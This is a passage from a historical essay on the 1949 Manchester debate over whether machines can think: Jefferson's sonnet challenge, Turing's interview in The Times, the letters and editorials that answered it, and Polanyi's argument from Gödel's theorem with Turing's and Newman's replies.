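Jefferson's evidence did not rule out a computer that could do what a brain does. Given enough storage, a digital machine can calculate a continuous process to as many decimal places as anyone needs, as Turing said in 1950. The disagreement is then about how much of the brain's chemistry matters for thinking. If thought depends only on the pattern in which nerve cells fire, a fairly coarse imitation might be enough. If it depends on fine chemical detail throughout the brain, the machine might need more storage than anyone could ever build. And if feeling requires the actual chemicals, no amount of calculation would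 produce it. Physiologists in 1949 could not tell which of these was true, so Jefferson's evidence was a better reason for caution than for a firm conclusion.

### The sonnet

Jefferson began his best-known passage by conceding that a machine might solve problems in logic, since he thought logic and mathematics were much the same thing. This was a large concession, because people had long regarded logic and mathematics as the highest uses of the mind, and they were what Newman and Turing most wanted machines for. He had already allowed that a toy could move in a lifelike way, and he went on to grant that a machine could signal emotion artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

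Jefferson then said we could not agree "that machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and not by a "chance fall of symbols". The machine would have to "not only write it but know that it had written it". He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, be warmed by flattery, be charmed by sex, or be made miserable by its mistakes. (Valves, or vacuum tubes, were glass components that did the switching in early computers.) In the journal, as quoted by the website Artefacts of Writing (2023), the list ends with the machine being "angry or depressed" when it cannot get what it wants. *The Times*, which reported the passage the next day, had "angry or miserable", and both wordings are still in circulation.

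Jefferson was asking for three things at once: a performance, the right inner cause of it, and knowledge of having done it.

Any reader can check the performance. There was no sonnet-writing machine to speak of in 1949, but there is now. Artefacts of Writing gave ChatGPT a request that Turing made up for his 1950 paper, for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and it produced fourteen rhyming lines in less than five seconds. Readers may disagree about whether the poem is any good, but they can judge it from the text alone.

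The inner cause is much harder to check, because nothing on the page shows whether the writer felt anything. An observer who could inspect the program might at least find out whether the symbols fell by chance. But ruling out chance would not establish feeling. Jefferson considered only these two possibilities, and there are others. A program might choose its words by rules of metre and sense, or by what it had learnt from earlier poems, without feeling anything.

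Readers of human poetry also cannot tell whether a poet wrote in grief or as an exercise, yet nobody concludes that poets have no minds. The best defence of Jefferson is that we have other evidence about people. A poet has a body, glands and nerves like our own, and we know from our own case what usually goes with them. We have no such evidence for a rack of valves. On this reading, Jefferson's points about hormones and nerve chemistry are part of the same argument, because they explain why he would believe a poet and not a machine. Turing replied in 1950 that a demand for inner proof, applied consistently, would leave each of us certain only of our own mind. His reply is strong against a demand for certainty but weaker against an argument from likeness, which Jefferson could have made.

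Knowing that one has written a sonnet can mean keeping track of one's own work and telling it apart from other people's, which an observer can test with questions. When Artefacts of Writing asked ChatGPT another of Turing's questions, about the first line of "your sonnet", "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", the program answered that the line was Shakespeare's. Even the Manchester prototype could have stored a mark beside its own output, so Jefferson presumably meant that the machine should also be aware of what it had done, as a poet is.

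No outsider can check that directly, and asking the machine does not help. If a machine can easily be made to signal feelings it does not have, its claim to be aware is weak evidence. The same must hold for denials. When ChatGPT told the same questioner that it "cannot have personal experiences or emotions", that was no better evidence than the opposite statement would have been.

The two halves of the passage also fit together poorly. "Not until" suggests that Jefferson would change his mind once a machine met his terms, but those terms include felt emotion, and he went straight on to say that no mechanism could feel. If that is true, no machine can ever qualify, however good its sonnets are, so the argument depends entirely on the claim about feeling. His evidence for that claim, from the glands and the nerve cell, shows that computers of 1949 lacked a great deal that brains have. It does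 not show that no mechanism could have it. To show that, he would need something like Descartes's soul, since a gland is arguably a mechanism too.

His conclusion was also narrower than people often take it to be. He set conditions for agreeing that machine *equals* brain. A machine could fall well short of that and still think, just as a dog can think a little without being able to write sonnets. Jefferson himself did not distinguish thinking from equalling a brain. On the same page he wrote, "When we hear it said that wireless valves think, we may despair of language."

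Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester who attended the October seminar, defended this remark in a 1952 article. He argued that by a machine we usually mean something that has no private life of its own and lacks consciousness, intelligence and will. Gonçalves notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* of the time defined a machine by contrast with a being that has "life, consciousness and will". On that usage "thinking machine" is close to a contradiction, which probably explains why Jefferson disliked the phrase. But the dictionary recorded how people used the word when machines were looms and steam engines, and nobody could learn from it what a computer would be able to do. If a computer did turn out to think, people would have had to change the definition.

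### Political dogmas and religious belief

In the middle of the oration, Jefferson also objected on political and religious grounds. He said that the idea of machine-like thinking suited "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness", and that it wore away religious beliefs, which he called "mainstays of social conduct".

Jefferson did not name the dogmas. Hartree had spoken of Nazism in 1946, but by the summer of 1949 the Cold War was under way, and a London audience would more likely have thought of Soviet communism, whose official philosophy was materialist. Jefferson also did not explain how the harm would come about, so we can only guess. Presumably a government that regards people as machines will feel free to adjust them, or to scrap those that do not work, since it has no duty to make a machine happy. And people who regard themselves as machines may stop believing that they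 have souls or are responsible for what they do, and may behave worse as a result.

Jefferson defended religion for its usefulness, calling its beliefs mainstays of conduct without arguing in this passage that they were true. His complaint about their erosion was slightly awkward, since later in the same lecture he placed the soul in the speech areas of the brain. A worried believer might have found that as unsettling as anything in Wiener. Jefferson seems to have thought that mind depends on living tissue but that living tissue is not machinery, and it is not obvious that religious belief is any safer on that view than on Turing's.

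Jefferson's worry may explain why he asked for so much before he would agree that machines could think, but it is not evidence about whether they can. It is reasonable to want very good grounds before spreading a belief that would do great damage, and Jefferson thought the grounds in 1949 were an analogy and some excited talk. Most of his physiological arguments support caution in public, but they cannot support the flat statement that no mechanism could feel.

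Jefferson worried about what people would do to one another, and to their own morals, if they came to think of themselves as mechanical. In the passages that historians quote, he expressed no fear that computers would become clever enough to be dangerous, since he was sure that they had no minds. He considered the Manchester computer a useful calculator and thought other people talked nonsense about it. Turing's 1951 remarks about machines taking control are nearly the reverse of Jefferson's worry, because Turing assumed that machines could think, which Jefferson denied.

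## The dispute in The Times and the medical press, June 1949

Most people who heard of Jefferson's argument in June 1949 learned of it from *The Times*. On Friday 10 June, the morning after the oration, the paper reported it on page 2 under the headline "No mind for mechanical man" and quoted the passage about the sonnet. The full text was not published until 25 June, so Turing, who replied within a day, had probably seen only the newspaper's version. This may be why he did not mention hormones or the chemistry of the nerve impulse to the paper.

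### How Turing came to be in the newspaper

The paper wanted an answer from Manchester. Newman, who had set up the computer project, was flying back from Belfast that day, and the request went to Turing. In a letter quoted by Gonçalves, Newman's wife, the writer Lyn Irvine, told a friend on 24 June that *The Times* "wired Alan, who isn't on the telephone, to ring their office", and a reporter interviewed him when he rang.

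Turing's nephew Dermot gave a different account at a conference, according to Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*. He said that Alan took the call because he was the only one in the office, and that he nearly lost his job over it. Irvine is the better witness, since she knew both men and wrote within two weeks. She mentions Turing's shock and a "wretched weekend", but no threat to dismiss him, at least in the passages that historians quote.

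Turing's remarks appeared on page 4 on Saturday 11 June, in an article that also described the machine. AbeBooks' *Interview on the future of computing*, a dealer's description of an original copy, quotes the reporter on the "mass of untidy wires, valves, chassis, and display tubes" and the pattern of dots that showed what information the machine held. Somebody had apparently seen the machine or a picture of it, so the telephone call may not have been the paper's only source.

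The article also discussed the solution of a problem "which was started in the seventeenth century", but did not name it. This was almost certainly the search for Mersenne primes, named after a French friar who wrote about them in 1644. The University of Manchester's *Mark 1 Story* credits Newman with choosing these primes as a suitable subject for a computer, and says that he and Turing began working towards the calculation on the Baby in the summer of 1948.

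*The Times* reported that Jefferson's oration had "disclosed" the news of the experiments. The Manchester computer had been running, in one form or another, for almost a year by then, but it became a national story only after his lecture against thinking machines. Irvine wrote that the oration "broke the peaceful silence" and prompted coverage first in *The Times* and then in the tabloids.

Scholars give the article two different headings. Gonçalves cites it as "Calculus to Sonnet", while the humanities scholar Willard McCarty places it in a series called "The Mechanical Brain". *Turing's shadow and foretaste* (Mcgann and Rovira, 2021) takes up a question of McCarty's. Both headings are probably right. Three days later *The Times* printed a reader's letter about Turing under "The Mechanical Brain", and newspapers usually print a letter under the heading of the article it answers. That heading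 also suits an article about wiring and old mathematical problems better than "Calculus to Sonnet", which fits only the part with Turing's remarks. The most likely arrangement is a main heading with a smaller one further down, but this is a guess based on how people cite the article.

Gonçalves thinks it unlikely that the Times reporter rewrote Turing's remarks, because the wit is so typical of him. The remarks also resemble Turing's 1948 report, in which he had already listed "fields" in which a machine might practise and had written about people's reluctance to admit "rivals in intellectual power". Still, the accuracy of the quotations is open to question. Irvine wrote of "the fantastic remarks attributed to Alan Turing", said that he stammered badly when he was nervous or puzzled, and called him "wildly innocent about the ways of reporters". Turing had a great shock when he saw the article,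 probably because he found an unguarded conversation in a national newspaper, but he may still have meant what he said.

### What Turing claimed

Turing began by calling the machine "only a foretaste of what is to come", a phrase the Bank of England later put on the £50 note. He said that people would need some experience with the machine before they knew its capabilities, and that it might take years to "settle down to the new possibilities". He gave no date, although in 1946 he had given reporters forecasts of 30 and 100 years.

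This does not answer Jefferson directly, since he had never denied that computers would improve. But the remark about experience conflicts with the way he argued. Jefferson concluded from his idea of a mechanism that no mechanism could ever feel pleasure or grief, while Turing thought people would have to build the machines and try them. The remark also conflicts with Hartree's view that people do all the thinking beforehand.

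Turing then made his largest claim, that he saw no reason to exclude the machine from any field "normally covered by the human intellect", and no reason why it should not eventually "compete on equal terms". He meant that he knew of no obstacle, which was not quite a prediction that it would, and that anyone who thought there was one had to identify it. Jefferson had identified one, the machine's lack of feeling, but Turing did not address it.

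Readers could easily misunderstand which machine Turing meant. The Manchester prototype could compete with people only at arithmetic. He must have meant a machine of the same general kind, with vastly more memory and a program that nobody yet knew how to write. This follows from his work on the universal machine, which few readers of *The Times* are likely to have known about.

The claim also goes well beyond Jefferson's challenge. Jefferson had granted that a machine might solve problems in logic, but had insisted on poetry and music as the test. Turing claimed every intellectual field, which would include law, medicine and history, though he named none of them. Jefferson had asked whether a machine could equal a brain, which is a question of likeness. Turing also introduced the idea of competition, in which one side may lose. He still claimed only equality, and did not tell *The Times*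 that machines would surpass people, as he would in 1951, or mention control.

Turing's remark about sonnets was his only direct answer to Jefferson. He said, "I do not think you can even draw the line about sonnets", then called the comparison slightly unfair because a machine's sonnet "will be better appreciated by another machine". Turing was serious in denying the line Jefferson had drawn, but readers disagree about the second part. A 2018 Oxford University Press blog post takes it as satire on utopian hopes for computers, while accepting that Turing believed a machine could write poetry. Gonçalves thinks the satire was aimed at Jefferson's remark. This fits the occasion better, because Jefferson had brought up sonnets and there is no sign that anyone at Manchester had been promising machine poetry.

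The joke also contains an argument that people might be poor judges of a machine's poems if the machine had learnt from experiences quite unlike ours. This is in keeping with Turing's 1947 plea for "fair play" for machines.

But the joke assumes that a machine can appreciate a poem, which Jefferson would not have accepted. James Rovira makes this objection in replying to McCarty in *Turing's shadow and foretaste*. He accepts that a machine could write a sonnet but thinks appreciating one is an emotional response that depends on an organic body, and that machines have no desires or frustrations to draw on. This is very close to Jefferson's position. Turing did not answer it in *The Times*, where he discussed what machines could do and left aside what they might feel.

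Retellings soon made Turing's joke cruder. The *British Medical Journal* reported Turing as saying that a machine's sonnet "might require another machine to appreciate it". In 1960 Jefferson recalled him saying that a machine might not write a sonnet Jefferson could understand but would soon write one that another computer might enjoy. Turing had said only that another machine would appreciate it *better*, so people might enjoy it too, and he had not said "soon".

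The reporter paraphrased Turing's last claim, that the university was really interested in investigating the possibilities of machines for their own sake. Its research would aim to find how much "intellectual activity" a machine could manage, and how far it could "think for itself". Hartree had used that last phrase to describe what computers could not do, but there is no way to tell whether Turing or the reporter chose it here.

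This remark was about what a university planned to do, not about Jefferson's argument. Turing had no authority to make it, since thinking machines were not the laboratory's official business. It may have caused more trouble than the remark about the sonnet, because a reader could dismiss one mathematician's odd opinion but might well object to a university setting out to make machines think. The Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays opened his 1952 reply to Turing's *Mind* paper by recalling it as something Turing had said, without mentioning the university.

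### Trethowan and the Erewhonians

On 14 June, *The Times* published a reply from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk of Downside Abbey in Somerset. He urged "responsible scientists" to "be quick to dissociate themselves" from Turing's programme. Even "our dialectical materialists", he wrote, meaning Marxists, would feel they had "to guard themselves, like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines". He encouraged those who regarded human beings as free persons to ask how far "the rulers of our country" shared Turing's opinions, or might come to share them.

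In Samuel Butler's novel, a traveller reaches Erewhon, a country whose people have banned machinery. Sci Phi Journal recounts that they react to his watch with fear and anger. He finds the reason in an old text, "The Book of the Machines", which treats machines as an evolving species that could overtake mankind.

Trethowan's remark about hostility concerns people who think that a mind is only matter working in a certain way. On their view, a machine could have a mind of its own and might become an enemy, so they ought to be nervous about building one. Trethowan probably did not expect the Manchester computer to attack anyone. A monk who believed that thinking requires a soul would not have had this worry, because he would think the machine could never have a mind.

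Trethowan himself seems to have feared a government that agreed with Turing. Rulers who came to believe that people are a kind of machine might stop treating them as free. Jefferson had hinted at something similar when he spoke of "political dogmas" without saying whose, but Trethowan asked about the rulers of Britain. His question was reasonable, since the project depended on public money. He may not have known that the government had already ordered a computer built to the Manchester engineers' specification.

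The letter is a poor argument against Turing's opinion, because a claim does not become false when scientists dissociate themselves from the person who holds it. Trethowan's remark about the materialists is harder to dismiss. Anyone who believes that machines will one day match people in every intellectual field has good reason to wonder what those machines might do. Hostility does not automatically follow, since a machine could be clever without having goals that conflict with people's. But Turing had not discussed the matter in *The Times*, and his 1948 report, where he compared intelligent machines with a species that might supersede us, was unpublished.

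Within four days of the first report, one reader had shifted the dispute from whether machines can think to whether they would be dangerous and what the country's rulers believed. Turing had spoken publicly only of competition. His critic brought up hostile machines and Butler's novel, which Turing later cited, in about 1951.

### Newman tries to calm things down

*The Times* also printed a letter from Newman on 14 June. Trethowan's appeal appeared the same day, so Newman cannot have been answering it, though he was the kind of scientist Trethowan had in mind. He had his own reasons for writing, as the press had been pursuing him since midnight on Friday, when a subeditor on a local paper rang up for a story. By Sunday he was "getting a bit gruff". When he asked one reporter what the paper wanted, the reply was "Only to photograph your brain".

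Public interest lasted well beyond that weekend and spread to other computers. On 15 July, in his *Spectator* column, *Marginal Comment*, Nicolson (1949) praised an evening paper's article about the EDSAC, the new stored-program computer at Cambridge, for giving people who were bad at sums a good idea of what the machine could and could not do.

Irvine described Newman's letter as an attempt to clear things up. Newman explained his position more fully in a note that the *British Medical Journal* printed on 25 June, in the same issue as Jefferson's oration. He emphasised the machine's mathematical uses, and said that people could also code it to play "a legally correct game of bridge, poker, or chess". This was a modest claim, since a machine can follow the rules of a game without playing it well.

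Newman then distinguished two questions that the newspapers had treated as one. One was whether machines can imitate "all kinds of thought, logical, poetical, reflective". The other was whether they can imitate anything that deserves the name of thought and, if so, how much. He said people would have to ask the more modest question first, and that the most promising way to work on it was within mathematics.

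The distinction considerably weakens Jefferson's argument about the sonnet. If no machine could write a poem from felt emotion, then machines could not imitate every kind of thought, and Jefferson would be right on the larger question. But he would not have shown that machines cannot think at all, and many people would call the logic he had conceded to them a kind of thinking. Newman's proposal let the research go ahead without anyone having to settle the argument about poetry.

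Newman's note was milder than Turing's interview, but he did not disown what Turing had said. Hodges's judgement in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook that Newman would never have described the research as Turing did therefore seems too strong. Two weeks later Newman asked in print how much thought a machine could imitate, which is nearly the same as Turing's question about the degree of intellectual activity a machine is capable of. The main difference is that Newman presented this as a question worth investigating rather than as the university's programme.

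In private Newman was less guarded. Irvine wrote in her letter of 24 June that he hoped to teach the machine to see a joke. She said it would probably learn chess in the autumn, and he was to play the first game against it, with a bet that he would win. She could put up with that, though hearing the two men chat about the machine in the garden sometimes made her feel "very queer & uncomfortable". But Turing had said of a later stage that "we shan't understand how it does it, we'll have lost track", and she found this "a most disturbing prospect".

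Turing had made much the same point in his 1947 lecture, where he counted it in the machine's favour. Irvine saw a disadvantage. People who have lost track of how a machine works will find it harder to notice when it is going wrong, or to put it right, though she did not write that machines might take control. Her letter does not date the conversation, so Turing may have said this before Jefferson's lecture. Either way, he had the idea before the quarrel.

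### The British Medical Journal's editorial

The *British Medical Journal* printed an editorial, "Mind, machine, and man", in the same issue as the oration and Newman's note. Its writer cited Newman as the authority on what the machines could do, and quoted him on bridge, poker and chess. The writer called it "merely bad logic" to argue that, because a machine can symbolise certain processes of thought, machines will one day "fall in love, write sonnets, or rule their makers". The writer then mentioned Turing's remark about the sonnet, wrongly naming him as "Mr. A. W. Turing", and commented, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously".

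The writer was right that machines will not necessarily come to do everything a mind does just because they can do some of it. But Turing had not argued that way, and even if he had, showing that the argument was bad would not have shown that its conclusion was false. He had told *The Times* that he saw no reason why machines should not enter every intellectual field, and that people would have to find out by experience. To refute him, the writer needed to give such a reason.

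The writer was perhaps half right about whether Turing was serious. Denis Williams, who knew Turing at King's College, Cambridge, later recalled that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Turing was surely joking about which readers would like the sonnet best, but he was serious about machines that could rival people, which he had discussed at length in a lecture and an official report. Neither had been published, so a medical journalist could rely only on the newspaper.

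The editorial used the phrase "rule their makers", but Turing had said nothing of the kind to *The Times*. The writer may have got the idea from Trethowan's letter, the general excitement about Wiener's *Cybernetics*, or fiction. A leading medical journal was now denying in print that machines would one day be in charge, two years before Turing said that people should expect it.

The writer also treated falling in love, writing sonnets and ruling as fantasies of the same sort, although Jefferson's argument does not apply equally to all of them. Falling in love presumably requires feeling, and Jefferson thought that a genuine sonnet did too. Ruling requires the ability to make others do what one wants, and a machine might conceivably have that ability without feeling anything. Even if Jefferson had proved that no mechanism could feel pleasure or grief, he would not have shown that people had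 nothing to fear from machines.

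## Polanyi's argument from Gödel, September to October 1949

Jefferson had conceded logic and mathematics to machines, but not poetry. Polanyi disputed that concession in "Can the Mind Be Represented by a Machine?", a paper of a few pages that he dated 13 September 1949. He argued that mathematics itself includes work no computing machine can do. According to Gonçalves, he sent the paper to Newman and Turing several weeks before the October seminar and read it aloud there. Blum (2010), in *Michael Polanyi*, prints the text from a copy among Polanyi's papers in Chicago.

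The argument predates Polanyi. The American logician Emil Post had a version of it by 1921, and Cooper (2012), in *The Incomputable Alan Turing*, quotes Post's 1941 wording: "once the machine is made we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Before the quarrel, Turing already knew the argument well and knew that machines have such limits. He had studied what happens when someone keeps adding unprovable truths to a logical system in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), and he had stated and answered the objection in his 1947 lecture and his 1948 report. But Polanyi worked the argument out at more length than anyone else in Manchester, and he based a general view of the mind on it.

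Polanyi began by treating a computing machine and a formal system as the same thing, since each handles symbols by exact rules. Real machines break down and real rules can be ambiguous, so he asked his readers to imagine a machine that never goes wrong. Someone put a question mark beside this assumption in the margin of the Chicago copy. The assumption was open to question, because Turing's main reply was that an intelligent machine would have to make mistakes.

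### What Gödel proved

Around 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert began a programme to derive mathematics from a list of axioms by exact rules. A proof in such a system is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or derived from earlier formulas by one of the rules, so a clerk or a machine can check it without understanding it. Hilbert wanted a system that was consistent, meaning that it never proved both a statement and its negation, and complete, meaning that it could prove or disprove every statement in its language. In 1930 Gödel announced that no consistent system of this kind that contains ordinary arithmetic is complete.

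Let S be the usual axioms and rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers. Gödel's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Give each sign a code number, and pack the codes of a formula into one number. If "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup>, which is 90. Anyone can get the formula back by factorising 90. A whole proof becomes a single, very large number in much the same way.
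2. Checking a proof is now a calculation, so a claim about what S can prove becomes a claim about numbers, which S can express.
3. Gödel built a formula, G, that is true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of G in S.
4. Suppose S proved G. Some number would then be the code of that proof, and S could confirm this by calculation, which would prove the opposite of G. S would be inconsistent.
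5. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and in that case G is true.

S cannot refute G either, provided that S proves nothing false about numbers. G is the Gödel sentence of S.

The obvious repair is to add G to the axioms. The enlarged system, S+G, proves G in one line. But it also has more proofs than S had, so Gödel's recipe now yields a different formula, G<sub>1</sub>, which is true exactly when S+G does not prove it. Adding G<sub>1</sub> produces the same trouble one step further on:

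| System | Its axioms | A truth it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| S | the usual axioms of arithmetic | G |
| S<sub>1</sub> | those of S, and G | G<sub>1</sub> |
| S<sub>2</sub> | those of S<sub>1</sub>, and G<sub>1</sub> | G<sub>2</sub> |
| S<sub>ω</sub> | those of S, S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub> and so on, all together | G<sub>ω</sub> |

Even after infinitely many additions, the resulting system, S<sub>ω</sub>, is still a formal system with a Gödel sentence of its own. The Greek omega marks the place after all the ordinary numbers.

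### Polanyi's five steps

Polanyi first asked how we come to accept G when S contains no proof of it. We think about S from outside, see that it cannot prove G, and conclude that G is true. We can then do the same for S<sub>1</sub> and for every system after it. He argued that this procedure, "by its very nature, is incapable of formalisation", and that only a human mind could carry it out, and he regarded the argument as "conclusive".

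In the second step he named the ability "reflection", in which the mind considers its own reasoning and reaches a conclusion that lay outside the rules it had been following. He found support in the Polish logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. Tarski started from the paradox of the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is true if it is not true and not true if it is. He showed that a consistent formal language cannot have a word "true" that applies to its own sentences, because one could use that word to construct the Liar in the language. Discussing whether the language's sentences are true requires a richer language, called a meta-language, and discussing whether the meta-language's sentences are true requires a still richer one. "Our minds however are not similarly limited," Polanyi wrote, because we can always ask whether what we have just said is true.

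The third step turns from mathematics to law. French and Swiss reformers had tried to bind judges to a strict application of the written code, to stop them making law through interpretation. According to Polanyi, the reformers failed, and a body of interpretation grew up around the codes. He thought this inevitable and quoted Immanuel Kant to explain why. Kant argued that if we needed a second rule to decide whether a case falls under the first, we would need a third to apply the second, and so on. He concluded that judgment is a talent that can be practised but not taught. Polanyi added that nobody can build an unteachable talent into a machine.

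This argument is weaker than the one from Gödel. Kant's regress shows that somebody, or something, must eventually apply a rule without consulting another rule. A computer already does this, since its circuits carry out an instruction without a further instruction on how to do so. Polanyi could answer that the circuit merely behaves a certain way, whereas a judge can apply a law well or badly, but this does not show that a machine could never produce good judgments. As for a talent that people acquire only by practice, Turing had been proposing since 1947 to build a machine that would learn from experience.

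The fourth step extends the point to science. Polanyi said that there are no formal criteria for accepting or rejecting conclusions drawn from experience. He argued that whenever we rely on such a conclusion, we show that we believe in a power of the mind that a machine cannot have. He was probably right that nobody could write such criteria down, but people do many things by processes they cannot describe. To reach his conclusion, he needed to show that the brain does not judge conclusions by such a process, and he gave no argument for that.

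In the fifth step, Polanyi denies what he called mechanical determinism. If the brain works as a machine, it does not determine the mind, and if it does determine the mind, it must obey "some other hitherto inconceivable laws". Polanyi did not choose between the two. The conclusion follows if the earlier steps are sound, but it is a large one to draw from a theorem about arithmetic. Copeland points out that the argument from Gödel, if it works at all, works against a very broad range of machines, including imaginary ones far more powerful than any computer. It is hard to say what kind of scientific account of the mind would then be left.

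### The notes in the margin

An unknown reader wrote three comments on the Chicago copy. Blum compared the handwriting with manuscripts in the Turing archive and thinks it could be Turing's. Newman is another possibility, since he had also received the paper and knew the logic as well as anyone in Manchester.

One comment corrects Polanyi's statement that Gödel's theorem was about "arithmetic and advanced geometry". The reader wrote "rather: number theory". The other two dispute Polanyi's claim that nobody could formalise the procedure. The reader answered "no", and then, more carefully, "not in the same language. But we can formalize the meta-language." The reasoning that leads us to accept G can be written out as a proof in a larger system whose axioms include the statement that S is consistent, and a machine working in that system will prove G.

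Blum thinks this reader was arguing for something Polanyi already accepted, because Polanyi had made meta-languages part of his case. The objection seems stronger than that. Polanyi treated each move to a richer language as an informal step that only a mind could take, and the reader denied this.

The last comment, beside the claim that our minds are not limited as formal languages are, reads "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." This is also right. The Liar is a sentence of ordinary English, and anyone who applies the word "true" to every English sentence, including the Liar, runs into a contradiction. The usual solution is to keep the levels of language apart, as Tarski did. Polanyi compared a mind that is allowed to move from one language up to the next with a machine that must stay in one language, but the question was whether a machine could also move up.

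### Newman's rule and Turing's machine

Newman made the same reply when he opened the discussion on 27 October. As the notes of the seminar by Turing and others have it, he said that the new sentences come from "a definite rule", which means that a machine can produce them too. The program would be short:

1. Start with the axioms of S.
2. Write down the Gödel sentence for the present list of axioms, using Gödel's recipe.
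3. Add that sentence to the list.
4. Go back to step 2.

Polanyi eventually conceded that a machine could carry out the procedure he had said only a human mind could. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), which Gonçalves quotes, he wrote that Turing had shown in October 1949 how to devise a machine that would construct an endless series of Gödel sentences and assert them as new axioms. Nobody has to reflect on anything while such a machine runs, and Polanyi now called the process "routine".

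This machine does not appear in the surviving notes, which record only that Turing stressed the universal machine, "capable of turning itself into any other machine". This bears on the argument because a computer that can run any program is not tied for ever to the system it started with. Blum also mentions a one-page statement in Polanyi's papers, on which Polanyi wrote Turing's name, about machines that test the descriptions of other machines to see whether those machines will print digits for ever. It may come from the same exchange, since Turing's theorem that no machine can do this without fail is closely related to Gödel's.

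Polanyi could have replied that the program above will in time assert G, G<sub>1</sub>, G<sub>2</sub> and all the rest, but never G<sub>ω</sub>, because everything it asserts belongs to S<sub>ω</sub>. A logician who studies the program can see that G<sub>ω</sub> is true. Newman could then have written a better program that asserts G<sub>ω</sub> and goes beyond it, and the logician could have found a truth that this one missed as well. The exchange could continue indefinitely, because somebody can always find a truth that a given machine does not prove, and somebody can always build a machine that follows a stated rule for finding such truths.

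At the seminar Polanyi fell back on what he called the "Semantic Function", which he placed outside what people can formalise. In a later explanation that Blum quotes, he said that a formal system proves things only for a person who knows what the symbols mean, takes the axioms to assert something, and accepts the proofs as proofs. On this view, Turing's machine prints strings of signs, and a person has to take them as truths. This is a serious position, but it no longer needs Gödel, because if a machine cannot mean anything by G<sub>ω</sub>, it cannot mean anything by 2 + 2 = 4 either.

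### Is the system consistent?

The whole series depends on the condition that S is consistent, which Polanyi passed over quickly. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if S is consistent, G is true. S itself can prove this conditional, so a machine confined to S can prove it too. To conclude that G is true, the logician must add the belief that S is consistent.

Hardly anyone doubts this for ordinary arithmetic, but people have been wrong about more ambitious systems. In 1932 the American logician Alonzo Church, who later supervised Turing's doctorate, published a new foundation for logic, and three years later two of his students proved it inconsistent. An inconsistent system of the usual kind proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, which is then false. Someone who had reflected on Church's system, trusted it, and asserted its Gödel sentence would have asserted a falsehood.

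The condition matters even more when the machine is supposed to be a person. Suppose that some formal system describes everything a certain mathematician would ever assert. It would be very long and would contain the mathematician's mistakes, so it might well be inconsistent. Even if it were consistent, the mathematician could hardly tell by inspecting it. Polanyi's argument shows that a logician who has a machine's full description, and good reason to trust it, can find a truth that the machine cannot prove, but it does not show that logicians could do this with a machine that matched their own minds.

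### Machines that make mistakes

Turing gave his own answer to the objection in the 1947 lecture. As he stated it, no machine can sort all the formulas of certain logical systems correctly into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for the purpose must sometimes give no answer, while a mathematician would look for new methods and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing replied that one could let the machine give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods, he said, and we forgive them and give them another chance, but the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". This was the reasoning behind his remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. He added that several theorems prove almost exactly that, but they do not address how much intelligence a machine may show if it is not expected to be infallible.

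Turing's 1948 report gives the example of the mathematician Gauss, who as a small boy had to add up something like 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54 and immediately wrote down 483. He had presumably noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps and used a short cut. Turing then imagined a page of such sums, in which the sixth begins 23 + 34 + 45 and goes up by elevens as far as 100, but continues with 112 instead of 111. Gauss might have missed the change and got the sum wrong by using the same short cut that had made him quick. The duller children, adding one number at a time, would not have made that mistake.

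The reply fits Polanyi's paper well because he had compared a machine he assumed never errs with a mind whose insights he took to be correct. If both may err, Gödel's theorem no longer separates them. A machine that guesses, finds it has contradicted itself, and withdraws the guess is still following a program. But the statements it never withdraws need not form a formal system, and if they don't, Gödel's theorem does not apply to them directly.

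Turing's reply is limited, because making mistakes does not by itself make a machine intelligent, and a logician who accepts the Gödel sentence of ordinary arithmetic is not making a lucky guess. Turing had shown that the theorem leaves room for an intelligent machine, but he still had to show how to build one that would find good new methods. In 1947 he said only that it should learn.

The theorem is also narrower than Polanyi made it out to be. Most of the truths that a given machine cannot prove are sentences nobody would care about except as examples. A machine that cannot prove them could still do better than people at chess, medicine or administration.

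### What Turing had found in 1939

Turing's 1939 paper deals with how to continue the series once each rule has run out, which Newman's rule does not settle. Mathematicians use ordinals to number the places beyond the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and much later ω + ω. Turing attached a system of logic to each ordinal of a suitable kind and asked whether such a sequence is complete, meaning that every problem has a solution somewhere along it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) describes the simplest case, in which each system gains an axiom stating that the one before it is consistent. This has much the same effect as adding the Gödel sentences.

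Turing got a positive answer for one important class of statements, those asserting that every whole number passes some test a machine can carry out. An example is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a statement of this kind is true, one of the systems proves it. At first sight this seems to get round Gödel's theorem.

The difficulty is finding the right system. To tell a machine how far along the series to go, somebody has to write the ordinal down in some notation, and the same ordinal has many notations. Turing's proof takes a true statement and builds a special notation for it, which is proper only if the statement is true, so anyone who could see that the notation was proper would in effect already know that the statement was true. Cooper explains that such a scheme can be complete, or it can give the same results whichever notation one chooses for an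 ordinal, but it cannot do both. In a letter to Newman of about 1940, Turing called the proof "completely useless for the purpose of actually producing proofs".

No machine can pick out all the proper notations without ever making a mistake, so anyone who continues the series past every fixed rule needs another way to recognise them. In the paper Turing called this kind of judgment "intuition" and distinguished it from "ingenuity", the knack of finding a proof that anyone can then check. With enough time, a machine can do without ingenuity by searching through all the possible proofs, but the search does not remove the need for intuition. In another letter of that period he told Newman that even choosing a machine to check proofs "involves intuition", and he found Newman's attitude to mathematics much more "radically Hilbertian" than his own.

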